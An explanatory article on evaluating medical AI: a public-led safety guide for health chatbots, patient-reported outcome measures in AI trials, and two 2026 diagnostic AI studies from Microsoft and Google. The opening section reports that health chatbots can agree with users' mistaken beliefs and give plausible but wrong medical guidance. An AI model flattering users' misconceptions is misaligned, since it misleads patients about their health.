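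The public has a larger formal role in this project than it had in STANDING Together. According to the University of Birmingham's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots*, three public co-investigators and a public steering group set the programme's direction. The team wants to reduce harm without discouraging people from using chatbots. It warns that chatbots can give plausible but wrong medical guidance, agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, reinforce social biases and expose private information.

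The health technology outlet DHInsights reports that the team has identified some early "red lines": people should not enter information that identifies them, rely on a chatbot in a medical emergency or use one to calculate a dose of medicine. Alderman also hopes to advise users to check a chatbot's answers against trusted sources, according to Nutrition Insight's *World’s first AI chatbot safety guide underway*.

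Some of this advice, such as the warning about doses, may soon be out of date because newer models make fewer mistakes. The privacy warning will last longer, because a more accurate chatbot can still expose what a user types. The University of Birmingham's *The Health Chatbot Users' Guide* lists the project as running until the end of March 2027.

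## Patient-reported outcomes as a measure of medical AI

Checking a tool for bias can show whether it works equally well for every group, but not whether it makes anyone feel better. To find that out, researchers have to ask patients about their health. At Birmingham, the Centre for Patient Reported Outcomes Research does this work. Its director, Melanie Calvert, co-wrote two papers about AI in the March 2023 issue of *The Lancet Digital Health*. One is the viewpoint by Cruz Rivera and colleagues. In the other, Calvert and her co-authors counted how many trials of medical AI include plans to ask patients about their health.

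Liu is an author of both papers but belonged to the university's eye research unit, not the Centre. She had written the SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI guidelines with Calvert and Cruz Rivera of the Centre in 2020, and Denniston belonged to both the unit and the Centre.

Both papers are mainly about patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs), which are questionnaires that researchers have tested to make sure they measure what they should. Some, such as the Oxford Knee Score, cover one condition. Others, such as the EQ-5D, ask about general health, including pain, anxiety and mobility. Cruz Rivera and colleagues explain that a general questionnaire allows comparisons between illnesses but can miss a change that matters to people with one of them.

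### Three uses of patients' reports

The viewpoint describes three ways to use patients' answers in medical AI. The first is to feed them into a model. Some cancer drugs, called immune checkpoint inhibitors, help the immune system attack a tumour but can also make it attack healthy organs, occasionally with fatal results. Researchers trained a model to predict these side effects from patients' symptom reports and from side effects that physicians had confirmed. Its predictions were accurate, but the data came from only 34 patients and nobody had tested the model on patients from elsewhere. A doctor would also have to investigate any warning, because in people with lung cancer the same symptoms often mean the cancer is growing.

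The second use is to predict patients' answers. In a pilot study of knee replacement, a model combined questionnaires with facts such as weight and medical history to estimate whether a patient would improve by at least the "minimal clinically important difference". This is the smallest change that patients themselves consider worthwhile. A surgeon could then tell a patient how many similar people got better, stayed about the same or got worse, and the patient might decide against the operation.

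The third use is to judge whether an AI tool helps. The viewpoint's example is MAPREHAB, a trial for people recovering from hip or knee surgery. A device called GaitSmart measures how everyone walks, but only one group gets a personal exercise plan based on the results. The researchers compare the two groups on how they walk and how they answer the EQ-5D and the Oxford hip or knee questionnaire.

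Only this third use can show that patients are better off. A model could predict pain after surgery perfectly without changing anyone's treatment. In MAPREHAB, however, the other group gets no personalised exercises, so a good result would show that the whole package works but not that the AI was needed. A physiotherapist might have written equally good plans. Patients also know whether they received a plan, which could lead those who did to rate their health more favourably, so it helps that the trial also measures their walking.

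Asking patients how they are can itself improve their health if someone acts on the answers. Cruz Rivera and colleagues cite a cancer trial in which patients reported symptoms online and the system emailed clinicians about problems. These patients lived longer, went to hospital less and had a better quality of life. The system used no AI, so developers of an AI version would have to show that it adds benefit beyond a simple alert.

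### Clinicians' judgment as the truth

The "ground truth" is the label developers treat as correct. When that label is a clinician's opinion, a test can show at most that AI matches clinicians, because a model that finds something they missed is marked wrong. Cruz Rivera and colleagues also object that such testing continues a "paternalistic medical model" in which what the doctor observes counts for more than what the patient feels.

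The study by Pierson and colleagues shows how much it can matter what a medical AI model is trained to treat as the truth. Their model learned to predict patients' own pain scores from knee x-rays, which came from a racially and socially diverse group. The researchers measured how much of the racial gap in pain the model's predictions and radiologists' standard grades could each explain, by comparing patients whose x-rays were rated equally bad and seeing how far the gap shrank. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%.

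If one group's average pain score were ten points worse than another's, the gap would still be about nine points among patients with the same grade from radiologists, but a little under six among patients with the same score from the model. The x-rays therefore held information about pain that the grades left out. If surgeons rely on those grades to decide whom to offer a knee replacement, some people with treatable pain may miss out. The study did not test whether surgery chosen with the model's help would relieve that pain.

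The case for patient questionnaires is strongest for pain, low mood and tiredness, which nobody else can observe directly. A biopsy is a much better guide than a patient's own report to whether she has cancer, because someone with an early tumour may feel well. Deaths and hospital admissions are also patient outcomes, but they can be counted without a questionnaire.

Cruz Rivera and colleagues argue that patient reports compare well with many objective clinical measures for precision. This is a fair reply to the objection that a pain score of seven means different things to different people, though a patient's expectations of a treatment can still bias a precise answer.

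### How many trials ask patients

Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2023), in *The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials of artificial intelligence*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a large international register, for trials of medical AI registered up to September 2022. They found 627 trials, of which 152 (24%) planned to use at least one measure that patients fill in. Finlay Pearce ran the search and wrote the first draft of the paper, which Liu helped revise.

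| Trials of AI tools | Number | With a patient-completed measure |
|---|---|---|
| For treatment | 183 | 90 (49%) |
| For monitoring or supportive care | 64 | 32 (50%) |
| For diagnosis | 217 | 12 (6%) |
| For screening | 76 | 5 (7%) |
| Used by patients | 176 | 95 (54%) |
| Used by clinicians | 395 | 31 (8%) |
| All trials | 627 | 152 (24%) |

Use of these measures also varied by illness, with more than half of the trials in mental health and in conditions such as arthritis including them. Of the 152 trials that used them, only 77, or 12% of all the AI trials, used one for a primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure.

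The 24% is a generous count because it includes scales for rating how easy a device is to use and questionnaires about the experience of care, neither of which shows whether anyone's health improved. Of the 152 trials, 39 used one of these measures and 15 used a visual analogue scale, a line on which patients mark, for example, how much pain they are in. Even if none of these trials also used a PROM, the other 98 did, so between 16% and 24% of AI trials used a PROM.

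This makes one of the paper's main claims hard to follow. Pearce and colleagues write that AI trials lag behind trials in general, comparing 7% with 27%. The same sentence also gives 25% for AI trials registered since December 2014. They do not explain the 7%, which would be about 44 trials, too few on any reading of their own counts. The 27% comes from trials registered between 2007 and 2013, and they think the general figure has probably risen since then.

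AI trials may well use patient-reported outcomes less often than other trials, but much of the difference could come from what the tools do. Nearly half of the 627 trials tested tools for diagnosis or screening, and those trials rarely used patient-completed measures. Among the rest, 40% did. It would be fairer to compare AI treatments with other treatments, and AI diagnostic tools with other diagnostic tools.

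The trend is also less encouraging than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the proportion of AI trials using PROMs rose between the start of the register and 2022. But the paper's yearly figures show patient-completed measures in four of eight trials in 2017 and 53 of 142 in 2021, a fall from 50% to 37%. Eight trials are too few to establish a decline, since a single trial would have moved the 2017 figure by more than 12 percentage points. The number of such trials clearly grew, and the University of Birmingham's *After 25 years of AI health tech research* described the result to the press in those terms.

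These figures are old. The search ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it missed the many later trials of similar chatbots, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since. The count also recorded the trials' plans rather than their results, and only nine of the 627 trials had published their findings.

### What questionnaires can miss

The low figure for diagnostic tools is partly defensible, because a diagnosis improves someone's life only if it leads to better treatment. Suppose a screening tool finds early disease in five more people out of every 1,000, and treatment raises each one's quality of life by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The average for all 1,000 rises by a tenth of a point, which almost no trial could detect. Pearce and colleagues accept that the importance of patient-reported outcomes depends on context, and say researchers should have a clear reason for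 using them.

Researchers could instead question the people whose care the tool is most likely to change. They would need to compare the answers cautiously, because the tool affects who gets a diagnosis, and so the diagnosed patients in the two arms of a trial may differ. The harm done by false alarms is easier to measure. A person who waits three weeks for a biopsy that turns out normal can report how anxious she was, while an accuracy figure would count her only as a false positive.

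Questionnaires also take effort, and the people who find them hardest may be those a trial most needs to hear from. Someone who is very ill, reads poorly or speaks another language may leave the form blank. If the sickest patients drop out, the average score improves even though nobody has got better. A relative can answer for a patient, as Pearce and colleagues suspect happened in some trials of advanced illness, but the answers then give the relative's view of how the patient feels.

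AI could reduce this burden. *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes* (2025) proposes AI interviewers that could explain a question, adapt it to the person's experience and check what an answer meant. Human interviewers can already do this, but they cost too much for large studies. An AI interviewer might help people who struggle with forms. It would also make scores less comparable, because two patients might in effect answer different questions. The article presents no trial of the idea and calls for rigorous evaluation.

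Even with a better interviewer, someone would still have to decide who chooses the questions. Pearce and colleagues, like the viewpoint, recommend that patients and the public help choose them, but did not count how many of the 627 trials had involved them in that choice.

### Two studies from October 2026

Microsoft, where Liu now works, published a study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 that measured no patient outcomes. Liu and 14 co-authors wrote an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation. A doctor or an AI system reads a short summary of a case, then asks questions and orders tests. One language model answers from the case file, and another compares the final diagnosis with the published one. The researchers also add up what the tests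 would have cost.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI system's accuracy on these cases was 83%, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The published diagnosis is a stronger ground truth than one clinician's opinion because it usually follows a long investigation.

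No patients took part in the simulation, so it has no patient-reported outcomes. The closest it comes to measuring patients' interests is the cost of the tests, which Nori and colleagues use as a rough stand-in for drawbacks such as delay and invasiveness. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary AI model treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis wrong. Microsoft's system asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

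A real patient would probably have been glad to avoid the scan. But price is a poor guide to what patients mind, since some cheap tests hurt more than expensive ones. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider discomfort and waiting times. Public contributors could have helped decide how much weight to give them, even in a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft is planning a hospital study, where researchers could ask patients directly.

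The other study, of a Google chatbot called AMIE, did ask them. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced its publication on 8 October. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study's paper, gives the details. Patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. It asked follow-up questions and suggested possible diagnoses, and their doctor received the transcript. Ninety-eight patients completed both the chat and the appointment.

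Patients' ratings were among the study's main outcomes. Most patients rated the conversation highly, especially for politeness and listening, and said they would happily use AMIE again. Their general attitude to AI also improved. Yet fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Most of the others were neutral or could not say, and few rated it poorly.

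Doctors who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, which covered empathy, understanding the patient's concerns, addressing them and looking after the patient's welfare. This supports the viewpoint's objection to relying on clinicians, since doctors' ratings alone would have made AMIE look more empathetic than patients found it. Brodeur and colleagues are not surprised by the gap, noting that doctors' and patients' views of a consultation are generally only weakly related.

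The ratings concern the conversation, not the patients' health. The researchers checked medical records eight weeks later to establish the correct diagnosis, but they did not list symptoms or quality of life among their outcomes. Pearce and colleagues' method would probably have counted the study as a trial with a patient-completed measure, so a trial in that category may not have measured whether people got better. Even a symptom questionnaire could not have shown whether the AI helped patients get better, because there was no comparison group and many urgent complaints clear up without treatment.

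The study also missed some patients whose views it needed. It admitted only people whose records listed English as their main language and who could use a laptop or desktop computer. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older. About 90% of participants completed each survey, so the questionnaires deterred few of them.

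Several of the questions suited a doctor better than a chatbot. One set came from the patient feedback questionnaire of the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors. On four items, including whether AMIE had involved them in decisions about treatment, more than a fifth of patients answered that they could not rate it or that the question did not apply. The researchers had told AMIE to leave treatment to the doctor. In interviews, patients raised topics more relevant to AMIE, such as where their data went and which health problems were too serious for it. If patients had helped plan the study, they might have added these topics to the survey.
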